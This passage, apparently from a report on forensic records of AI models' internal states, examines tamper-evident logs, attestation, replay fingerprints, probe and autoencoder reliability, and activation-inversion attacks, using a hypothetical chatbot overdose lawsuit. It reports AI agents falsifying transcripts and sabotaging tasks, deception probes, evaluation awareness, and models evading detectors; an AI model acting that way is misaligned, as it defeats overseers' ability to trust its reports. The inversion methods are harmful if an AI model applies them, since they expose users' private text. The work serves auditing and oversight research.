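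Triggered capture concentrates storage on suspicious runs. COAI's *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an undated research proposal, describes four levels of detail, from basic information about the run to complete activations. A warning sign, such as an attempt to access sensitive data, would switch the recorder to full capture for the next several steps. Yu and colleagues' software already supports a simple form of selection. When capacity runs short, it gives priority to requests that match a chosen pattern.

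A recorder that starts at the first alert misses whatever led up to it, and Reflection AI's probe for cyberattacks often gave its first alert only after the harm had begun. A company could hold recent activations in a temporary buffer and save them when an alert occurs, but the buffer for an agent that has processed a million tokens would take up 1.31 TB. Replaying the earlier part of the run would be more practical.

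What triggers recording matters just as much. If a company saved internal states only when a detector reacted, and none reacted to the Tylenol conversation, it would have only the text by the time the man complained. With replay, it could recompute the states after he complained.

Replay should therefore be the basis of most systems, but a few original activations would make it more credible. If a company saved them for a small random sample of runs, experts could replay those runs and measure how closely the new activations matched the saved ones. The company could also keep probe scores for all traffic for about $5.50 per billion tokens, and those scores would still be available if the model were lost.

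## Showing that a record is genuine

Suppose the company in the Tylenol case kept its probe scores and produces one in court, a "dangerous dose" score of 0.11 logged just before the reply. The man's lawyer suspects that the original score was 0.91 and that somebody edited it. Somebody may also have deleted an entry from another probe that raised an alarm, or the score may come from a different version of the model than the one that replied. Even if nobody altered the log, the company ran the recorder, so the court has to rely on the company's account of what it recorded.

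Established techniques guard well against editing and fairly well against deletion, and newer ones can check which model did the calculation. But they all protect false entries, such as those in the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified, just as well as true ones.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one changed character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

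$$H_i = \text{hash}(H_{i-1},\ \text{entry}_i)$$

For example, a toy hash chain could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new score in hundredths, and take the remainder after dividing by 97 as the new hash. If the chain starts from 10 and the first score is 0.12, the sum is 10 × 31 + 12 = 322, and the new hash is 31.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recalculated hash |
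|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 31 | 0.12 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 82 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 54 | 0.34 | 96 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 33 | 0.08 | 74 |

If an employee changes only the second score, anyone who recalculates its hash gets 2, while the log still contains 82. To hide the edit, the employee must replace that hash and every later one, which a computer can do in moments. The edited log is then consistent, so the edit can be detected only if somebody outside the company wrote down the original final hash, 33, and compares it with the edited log's final hash, 74. The same comparison also reveals whether an employee has deleted the last few entries, since the remaining hashes would still be consistent.

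### Merkle trees and missing entries

To check a chain, the lawyer would have to go through a long series of entries, most of them about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Under the same toy rule, the scores 0.12 and 0.91 give 75, and 0.34 and 0.08 give 92. Those two results combine into 89, the root of the tree.

To prove that 0.91 is in the log, the company only has to supply 12 and 92. The lawyer combines 12 with 91 to get 75, then 75 with 92 to get 89, which matches the root. A score of 0.11 would have led to 34 instead. In a real tree the 12 would itself be a hash, so the lawyer would learn nothing about the other customer, as long as the company mixed a random number into each entry before hashing it. Without the random number, anyone could try all 65,536 possible values of a two-byte score. The proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History*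 (2026) cites a design that needs only 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

Public logs of this kind already cover billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that sets technical standards for the internet, explains how such a log can expose an omission. The log issues a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand proof that the entry is in the log, and failure to provide it is evidence against the operator. The operator can also use the tree to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

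A chatbot could send a receipt to the man's phone along with its reply. If the company later had no matching entry, he could prove that one was missing. But a receipt covers only what the company chose to log, so he would get no receipt for a probe the company never ran.

### Timestamps, storage and custody

Outsiders can hold the final hash in several ways. With a trusted timestamp, the company sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it without seeing the log. Other designs, such as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), anchor the log to a blockchain. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), this shows only that a particular file existed by a certain time and has not changed since.

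The company can still rewrite any record that it has not yet timestamped, so the interval between timestamps matters. A daily timestamp would probably be enough in the Tylenol case, since the man didn't learn of the damage until days later, but it would be too infrequent for an incident that staff noticed within minutes.

A hash can show that a record has changed but cannot restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original by blocking changes and deletion until a set period ends. If the company administers that storage, outsiders still have to trust that the company configured it properly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the same point about an append-only log that the operator runs itself.

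The safest arrangement is for an outside body to hold the full record, as the NTSB does with a flight recorder after a serious accident, but this would mean sending intimate conversations to another organisation. A company could reduce the privacy risk by giving encrypted copies to one custodian and the key to another, so that neither could read them alone.

### Hardware attestation

All of this protection starts once an entry exists. Attestation can also provide evidence about the program that made it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the usual procedure:

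1. A program starts in a protected area of a server, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with.
2. The hardware or its built-in software calculates a hash of the program's code.
3. The program processes an input, produces a result and hashes the two together.
4. The platform signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the program's operator cannot obtain.
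5. A verifier checks the signature, compares the code hash with that of the published program, and recalculates the hash of the input and result.

One study used a signed document from a protected area of a server to prove that an AI agent had run a guardrail, a program that screens messages for harmful or false content. Verification detected all 210 simulated attacks on the guardrail's code, the signed document or the agent's reply. Running inside the protected area made replies and checks 25 to 38% slower, and the server cost 18.5 times as much, though still only $0.19 an hour. Whoever checks the document also has to trust the platform's owner, in this case Amazon.

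The content guardrail itself was much less reliable. It missed 46% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. The attestation is valid even when the guardrail is wrong, so the researchers warn against presenting the attestation as proof of safety.

An attested probe would have the same weakness and a second one. The attestation could prove that a published probe had turned a certain activation into 0.11, but not that the activation came from the man's conversation. In the guardrail experiments, the language model ran outside the protected area, which is often too small for a large model.

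Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, check a run of the model in pieces. The company runs the model on ordinary chips, stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and gives the customer hashes of them. If the customer later questions a run, a protected area recalculates a chosen block from its stored input and compares the result with the stored output, allowing for rounding. Only the verdict leaves the protected area, so the company can keep its weights secret.

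### Checking which model did the calculation

The model name in a log may be wrong. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, in which 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's original weights. Providers can save money by substituting a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a company publish a hash of its weights when it deploys a model. The hash commits the company to specific weights without revealing them, but someone still has to show that a particular run used those weights.

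Replay can show that a record is genuine. The company stores a small fingerprint of the activations during the original run, and an expert later runs the same text through the model and compares the new activations with the fingerprint. An ordinary hash is usually unsuitable because the slightest rounding difference between the runs would change it completely.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that rounding disturbs small numbers more than large ones. Once every 32 tokens, the method keeps the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's activation. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing the full activation would take 8,192 bytes per token for the smallest model tested.

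The verifier rejects the run if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude, or if the finer digits differ too much. Honest replays on other chips and software differed in at most 28 exponents. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used another model. The method made no errors in these tests, but it might make some in a new setting because the researchers chose the thresholds after examining the same kind of results. They also expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be harder to detect.

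The fingerprint's sensitivity to hidden instructions could matter a great deal to the man's lawyer. If the company had told the chatbot to keep its answers short and later removed that instruction from the transcript, replaying the edited transcript might not reproduce the original fingerprint.

Karvonen's group made the fingerprint smaller by multiplying the activation by a random matrix known to both sides, which reduces it to a few numbers. They tested how well it detected a subtle change, coarser rounding of the model's cached values, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest runs. With Llama-3.1-8B on matching chips, near-perfect detection required 0.375 bytes per token, against 0.75 for TOPLOC. When a larger model ran on one type of chip and the verifier used another, it required 30 bytes per token, against 54 for TOPLOC. The fingerprint could detect a bigger change, rounding the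 weights to four bits, from two tokens. The group's other method compares only the chosen tokens and needs no extra storage, but it took about 300 tokens to detect the four-bit rounding, and the Tylenol reply has only 48.

A matching fingerprint shows that the model produces these activations when it processes this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest company could write a reply by other means, run it through the model and store the matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the tokens against the random numbers used to choose them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds that a fingerprint from the last layer alone is not enough to verify the whole computation, which is a concern if the disputed readout comes from layer 21.

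#### Exact replay

Some researchers accept small differences between the record and a replay, and *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation. But any tolerance leaves some room to cheat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that replays can usually match to the last bit without slower software if the company logs the weights, the software, the chip type, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together at each step. When replays match exactly, a single ordinary hash of values from deep in the model can serve as a fingerprint of all the computation before that point.

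Cankaya used an emulator to reproduce the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, and found no differences in the blocks tested. The method fails with a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order, and the emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

An inspector can't replay everything, but random checks are effective against routine falsification. If a share $p$ of records is false and the inspector checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

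$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records chosen at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The same number of checks would almost certainly miss a single false record among a billion, so in a lawsuit an expert should replay the disputed run itself.

#### Sealing features before anyone asks

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes the closest thing to a sealed record of internal states. For each token, the provider takes the 32 strongest sparse-autoencoder features at one layer and hashes them with the model's name, the autoencoder's version, and hashes of the input and output. It puts the results into a Merkle tree and publishes the root with the reply, before it knows which positions a verifier will check. The verifier can later ask to see the features at random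 positions and compare them with reference values.

The verifier receives 224 bytes per request, and the extra work slowed the model by at most 2.1% when it handled 32 requests together. The test rejected all 17 substitute models and none of 112 honest runs. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among those honest runs, which guaranteed that none would be rejected. The upper limit on the false-positive rate, 2.6% with 95% confidence, is more useful. The largest model had 9 billion weights.

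Liu acknowledges that a provider could answer customers with a cheap model while running the advertised one alongside it to produce the features. This would save almost nothing, so a provider that only wanted to cut costs would have little reason to try it, but one that wanted to avoid liability might gladly pay to run both models.

### A ledger with room for internal states

The common ledger in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* could hold such fingerprints. Small programs called emitters report technical events to it automatically. People add their decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a safety requirement, with their names and reasons. Every entry has the same basic fields, including the time, the model, the person or system responsible, and the hashes that link it to the chain. Auditors can search the ledger to find out, for example, which version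 was live on a given night and who approved it.

The paper describes a working Python prototype that records datasets, training settings, test results and human decisions. For each request to a deployed model, it logs hashes of the question and the answer, the response time and, optionally, a short preview of the text. It links these entries in a SHA-256 hash chain. The paper argues that auditors can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this works only if they also have an outside copy of the final hash. The full architecture allows for signatures, outside timestamps and a ledger run by a neutral party.

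The prototype doesn't record internal states, though each entry has an open "details" field that could hold a probe score or an activation fingerprint. To protect privacy, the researchers prefer hashes and summaries to raw text. But nobody can replay a conversation from its hash, so the company would have to keep the exact tokens in a separate, restricted log and link them to the prototype's entries.

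### Who designs the log

Even if nobody can alter the ledger, the company chooses which probes to run and log, and it could pick ones that rarely trigger.

Outsiders could take over some of these decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests "audit profiles" setting minimum evidence for each sector. A profile for medical chatbots could require a probe for dangerous doses and specify when to run it and how accurate it must be on an agreed test. It couldn't specify the probe's weights, because every model needs its own. The company would have to train the probe itself or give an outside laboratory access to the activations to train it.

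A neutral party could also hold the signing key and sign each hash as it arrives. Then the company could not rewrite the log without being caught, but the key-holder could not tell whether 0.11 was the true score.

Signing entries promptly would also help. At 23:41 the company did not know that this man would sue. If it had to seal every score within minutes, it could not wait to see which conversations caused harm and falsify only those scores. It would have to falsify scores routinely, which random replays are good at catching. This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on outsiders being able to run the model. It also does not protect against a badly chosen probe, since an honest replay would reproduce the same misleading 0.11.

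## Whether a readout reports what the model computed

A sealed log can prove that the company's probe gave the Tylenol conversation a "dangerous dose" score of 0.11, but the score may still mislead the court. The probe may have misread an activation that did reflect the danger. It may have correctly read information that had no influence on the reply. Or the score may be accurate, but the engineers who named it "dangerous dose" may have meant something different from what a juror would assume. Researchers test for these problems separately, and a tool can do well on one test and badly on another.

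### Useful descriptions with false details

Developers train natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe a model's activations in text that a second model can use to rebuild them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the second model can rebuild an activation even from an incorrect description, because the description only has to identify the activation, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat.

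*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the details are wrong. The researchers took four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, had a language model split the descriptions into separate claims, and compared each claim with the text the original model was reading. The text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. For example, one passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three wrong names. The descriptions also contained a lot of real information. Given only a description, another model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time.

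These error rates may overstate the errors, because a true description of something the model had worked out for itself would also count as unsupported. But the man's lawyer would want to rely on that kind of claim, and nobody could tell a true one from an invented one by checking the transcript.

Better reconstruction does not seem to make the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as they trained NLAs for Claude. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites another experiment, in which the descriptions' plausibility, as judged by a language model, fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

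*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) explains why training fails to remove the errors. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a released NLA and checked whether the rebuilt activation got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, training seems to penalize most false details little or not at all. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject.

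Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the NLA developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente's group found little sign of such codes in the NLAs for Claude, but Dingeto's result shows that the training method allows them.

A direct reward for accuracy works better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are hard to fault. They also found that an NLA can be overtrained: after the first 100 of 500 steps,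 its descriptions got worse at revealing when a passage was written or how the model might be solving a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. An expert would therefore need to know which version of an NLA produced an entry and how that version performed on tests like these.

NLAs can nevertheless reveal information that a model has but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It usually did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did even better from the text alone. For some questions, a court might learn more by giving the transcript to a stronger model than by reading NLA descriptions.

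Anthropic trusts recurring themes more than single details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found support for this practice when they checked claims about the text. So "painkiller overdose" would deserve more trust than "a warning is likely next", especially if it appeared throughout the man's message. But the researchers could not test the practice on claims about the model's own reasoning, because they had no correct answers for comparison.

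### Feature dictionaries that resemble random ones

Several 2025 studies damaged confidence in sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They had a language model label each feature, then tested whether the label helped to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many cases, the labels did about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. An active feature labelled "liver" might therefore show only that the word "liver" appeared in the text.

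*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks. Adding the sparse versions to a researcher's toolkit brought no consistent improvement, even when data were scarce or badly labelled. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at steering a model's output towards a chosen concept.

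Later results are more mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tried to recover those features with four kinds of autoencoder. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three kinds found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. All four still captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. They had mostly found the most common features, so they may be of little help to an investigator interested in a rare event.

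Korznikov's group then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some parts of the autoencoders held at or near random values. These did almost as well on standard tests as normal autoencoders.

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
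| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a good average score on such tests cannot establish that feature 882 represents "risk of harm", though they don't prove that every feature is meaningless. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders that perform alike do not necessarily find the same features, so two honest experts could produce different lists of features from the Tylenol conversation.

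Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching them with tags people had given to posts on question-and-answer websites, and kept only the 50 best matches that also seemed able to influence the output. Increasing these features tended to make the model write about the labelled subject. The method worked nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as asking the model to mention the subject. This is good evidence for carefully selected features, but little evidence about the hundreds of thousands that nobody has checked.

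### Probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict threshold that a court would probably want. *AgentDecept* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

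The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's transcripts afterwards. The probe can therefore show that GLM's activations change when it reads about a falsified result, but not what Gemini computed while falsifying it. An expert would face the same problem if the company had deleted the chatbot's model and the expert had to replay the Tylenol conversation through a substitute.

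Other probes do well even at strict thresholds. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods and tested them on agents that were sabotaging their tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did by reading the text. The largest gap for any agent was 25 to 28 percentage points. The study also compared answers given under pressure with what the model had said it believed at another time, and tested whether probes could detect the mismatch when the written reasoning was missing. This comes closer to testing what the model represented than using labels based only on a text's wording.

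Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the pair of instructions used to create the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their deception probes' performance. Their best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations choose probes to match specific threats. But an investigator who doesn't know what kind of deception took place can't tell which probe to trust.

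Even a good probe can quickly become useless if the company continues training the model. In Dingeto's experiments, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The model still contained the information, and a correction to the probes' inputs restored their accuracy.

### Whether the state caused the answer

Researchers test for cause by changing an activation during a run and watching the output. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 that supposedly represents danger, they can remove that component from an activation $h$, which they call ablation, or add more of it, which they call steering:

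$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot d)\,d, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If neither change affects the reply, the model probably didn't use that direction to produce it, even if a probe can read the direction accurately.

Šekrst and Geld give an example that meets the standard they want. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The new answer came from the original model, so the researchers had a check that didn't depend on their own interpretation. However, this kind of analysis takes a lot of work for every prompt.

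Fraser-Taliente's group ran similar tests on NLA descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description suggested that the line would end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description around "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model by the difference. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect.

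Such tests show that a state can influence an answer, but not necessarily that it did so in the disputed run. A strong push can put a model into a state it would never reach on its own. The push may also have an effect only because it disturbs the model, so researchers need to compare it with an equally strong push in a random direction.

On their own, readouts are much worse at identifying causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of surprising responses and tested possible explanations by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

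The researchers then gave AI agents the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult NLAs, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, and this held for agents running on models from each of three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

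These agents could read activations but not alter them, and the same kinds of tool have helped uncover habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models. But Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness when they tested whether NLA descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design helped after the early steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

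In the Tylenol case, experiments on a replay would therefore be better evidence of cause than descriptions, however many there were. Suppose the probe score had been 0.91. An expert could remove the "danger" direction and generate the reply 30 times. If the advice stayed the same, the model had probably represented the danger without using that information. The expert could then delete the company's instruction to keep answers short. If a warning appeared in most replies, the instruction would be a likely cause of the bad advice.

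### What the label means

Even a direction that passes a causal test may have a misleading name. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, since steering would have the same effect in each case. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

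The same difficulty affects findings that a model "knew" it was in a test. NLA descriptions mentioned tests less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This would happen if the descriptions tracked such a belief, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it would also happen if they tracked a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model thought it was in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the figure only for comparisons.

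Labels on sparse features can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to Italian subjects but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another responded to "living room" in English but not in French. It separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after translation. If a "medicine overdose" feature had the same limitation, a court could not use its inactivity in a French conversation to determine whether the model had detected the danger.

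Words such as "deception", "fear" and "knew" are especially risky as labels because they already carry legal or moral weight. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat an NLA description as testimony, or its absence as proof of innocence. A safer log would use a plain name, such as "dose probe, version 3", and link it to the probe's training examples and test results. The expert would then have to justify any claim about what the model "knew" instead of relying on the label.

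### How much a flag should change the odds

Suppose a detector flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. Its likelihood ratio is how much more probable a flag is if the run is bad than if it is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{good})} = \frac{0.90}{0.01} = 90$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a run is bad by 90, so the probability after a flag depends heavily on the probability before it. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, a flag is right only about 0.9% of the time. If other evidence already makes it 30% likely that this run is bad, the flag raises that probability to about 97%.

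| | Scanning all traffic | Investigating a suspicious run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run is bad before the flag | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| Number of runs considered | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad runs flagged | 90 of 100 | 270 of 300 |
| Good runs flagged | 9,999 of 999,900 | 7 of 700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 97% |

A flag from the same detector can therefore be nearly useless as proof when it comes from a routine scan, but strong evidence when it confirms a suspicion that arose independently. A missing flag is also evidence. It is about ten times as likely for a good run as for a bad one, so it would reduce a 30% probability that a run was bad to about 4%. The company would certainly cite this if the logged score were 0.11.

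Both calculations fail if the researchers measured the error rates on data unlike the disputed run. If the detector flags 10% of good conversations of this kind, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9. A flag then raises a 30% suspicion to only 79%, and a flag from the routine scan is right less than 0.1% of the time. Models trained against a detector can also learn to evade it, which would make the old detection rates too high.

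The detection rate and the false alarm rate must also refer to the same unit. *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn but detections per run, so dividing one rate by the other does not give a likelihood ratio. If a run has 50 turns and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Running many probes causes a similar problem. With 20 independent probes that each flag 1% of good runs, about 18% of good runs will trigger at least one. A lawyer who shows the jury only the probe that fired, or only those that did not, would give a false impression.

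In the Tylenol case, the engineers could label only the messages, so a likelihood ratio of 90 would apply to the claim that the message mentions a dangerous dose, which nobody in court disputes. Their tests may provide no likelihood ratio for the claim that the model registered the danger.

### What would have to be validated first

Researchers would need examples in which they knew, independently of the probe, whether the model recognised a dose as dangerous. They could compare overdoses of drugs whose limits the model reliably states when asked with overdoses of obscure drugs whose limits it consistently gets wrong. If the probe scored both equally highly, it would be responding to the wording of the message rather than the model's assessment. This check is imperfect, since the model may state a limit correctly and still fail to apply it, but the check would expose a probe that reacted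 to any large number.

Before the score could carry much weight, the company or an outside laboratory would also have to do the following:

- Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, like the one that roughly matched the probes for users' age and gender.
- Run the same tests on a probe trained with shuffled labels and on activations from a network with random weights, to find out how good a result chance or wording alone can produce.
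- Measure errors on conversations like the man's, with the same model version and company instructions, and include misspellings, other languages and large but harmless doses.
- Remove and strengthen the direction during replays, with random directions for comparison, to see whether it affects the advice.
- Fix the threshold, the layer and the rule for combining scores before looking at the disputed conversation.

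Each important claim in an NLA description would need the same checks, repeated over several readings. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how a research team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards tasks on which it can measure success. More work of that kind would help courts if the tasks resembled the questions courts have to answer.

The number of test conversations needed depends on how people will use the score. If a probe raises no false alarms in 300 suitable harmless conversations, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. That might be enough for the man's lawyer if other evidence already pointed the same way. A company that scans all its traffic would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for even half its flags to be right, and showing that would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no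 false alarms.

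## What internal-state records reveal about users

Testing a probe on 30,000 harmless conversations means handling what thousands of people typed to a chatbot, often about their health, work or families. Deleting the text and keeping only the activations would not make the records anonymous. People can't read activations directly, but someone with a copy of the model can often turn them back into the text.

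### Recovering the text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models produce a different last-token activation for every prompt, apart from exceptions that ordinary training has zero probability of producing. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with identical activations.

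An activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so it is possible to recover a message one token at a time. Suppose someone has already worked out that the man's message begins "I just took". They try each candidate $v$ for the next token, run the model up to layer $\ell$, and keep the candidate that reproduces the stored activation:

$$\lVert F_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, v) - h_t^{(\ell)} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

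Here $F_\ell$ is the model's calculation up to that layer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Trying candidates in random order took about 65 minutes for a 20-token prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues cut this to 28 seconds by calculating which candidates were most promising. The method still works if rounding errors are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

Later work extended this to larger models and longer messages. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed all the tokens of a message at once and tested the method on questions that patients had sent to doctors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered input text from the last layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) made the task harder by training GPT-2 further and then attacking it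 using only the original public weights.

| Study | Model | Layer | Text | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | One fixed layer | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% of tokens |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits | One fixed layer | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% of tokens |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 30 billion weights | Fifth | Medical questions, about 112 tokens on average | 98 to 99.9% of tokens |
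| Fan and colleagues | Falcon3, 1 to 10 billion weights | Fifth | The same questions | 92 to 99% of tokens |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small | Last | 200 prompts of 10 tokens | 97.5% of prompts, without an error |
| Politis and Pappas | GPT-2, further trained | Sixth | 256 passages of 32 tokens | 94% of tokens, 14% of passages without an error |

The reconstruction errors do little to protect users' privacy. Słowikowski and Majewski found that most of them affected common function words, while the method recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker can also detect errors, because the activations recomputed after a wrong token stop matching the stored ones.

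All these attacks require the activation at every token, from a known layer, and the model's weights or a close copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. For a closed model, the danger comes from the developer's staff, a thief, or an outside expert given both the records and the model. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the last token's activation is enough in principle to recover the whole prompt, but they have no efficient way to do it. None of the tests used a leading closed model or a conversation of many thousands of tokens.

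Deliberately damaging activations does not reliably prevent someone from recovering the user's text. Fan and colleagues deleted half the numbers in each activation from the smallest Qwen3 model and still recovered 91% of the tokens in the medical questions. They recovered 76% at the seventh layer, so later layers may be somewhat safer. Strong random noise defeated the attack on this model but also ruined its answers. A company could add noise to an archived copy without affecting the answer the user received, but that much noise would probably ruin an expert's readouts too. Politis and Pappas compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 and still recovered 19 to 69% of the tokens, depending on the layer.

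### Facts the user never stated

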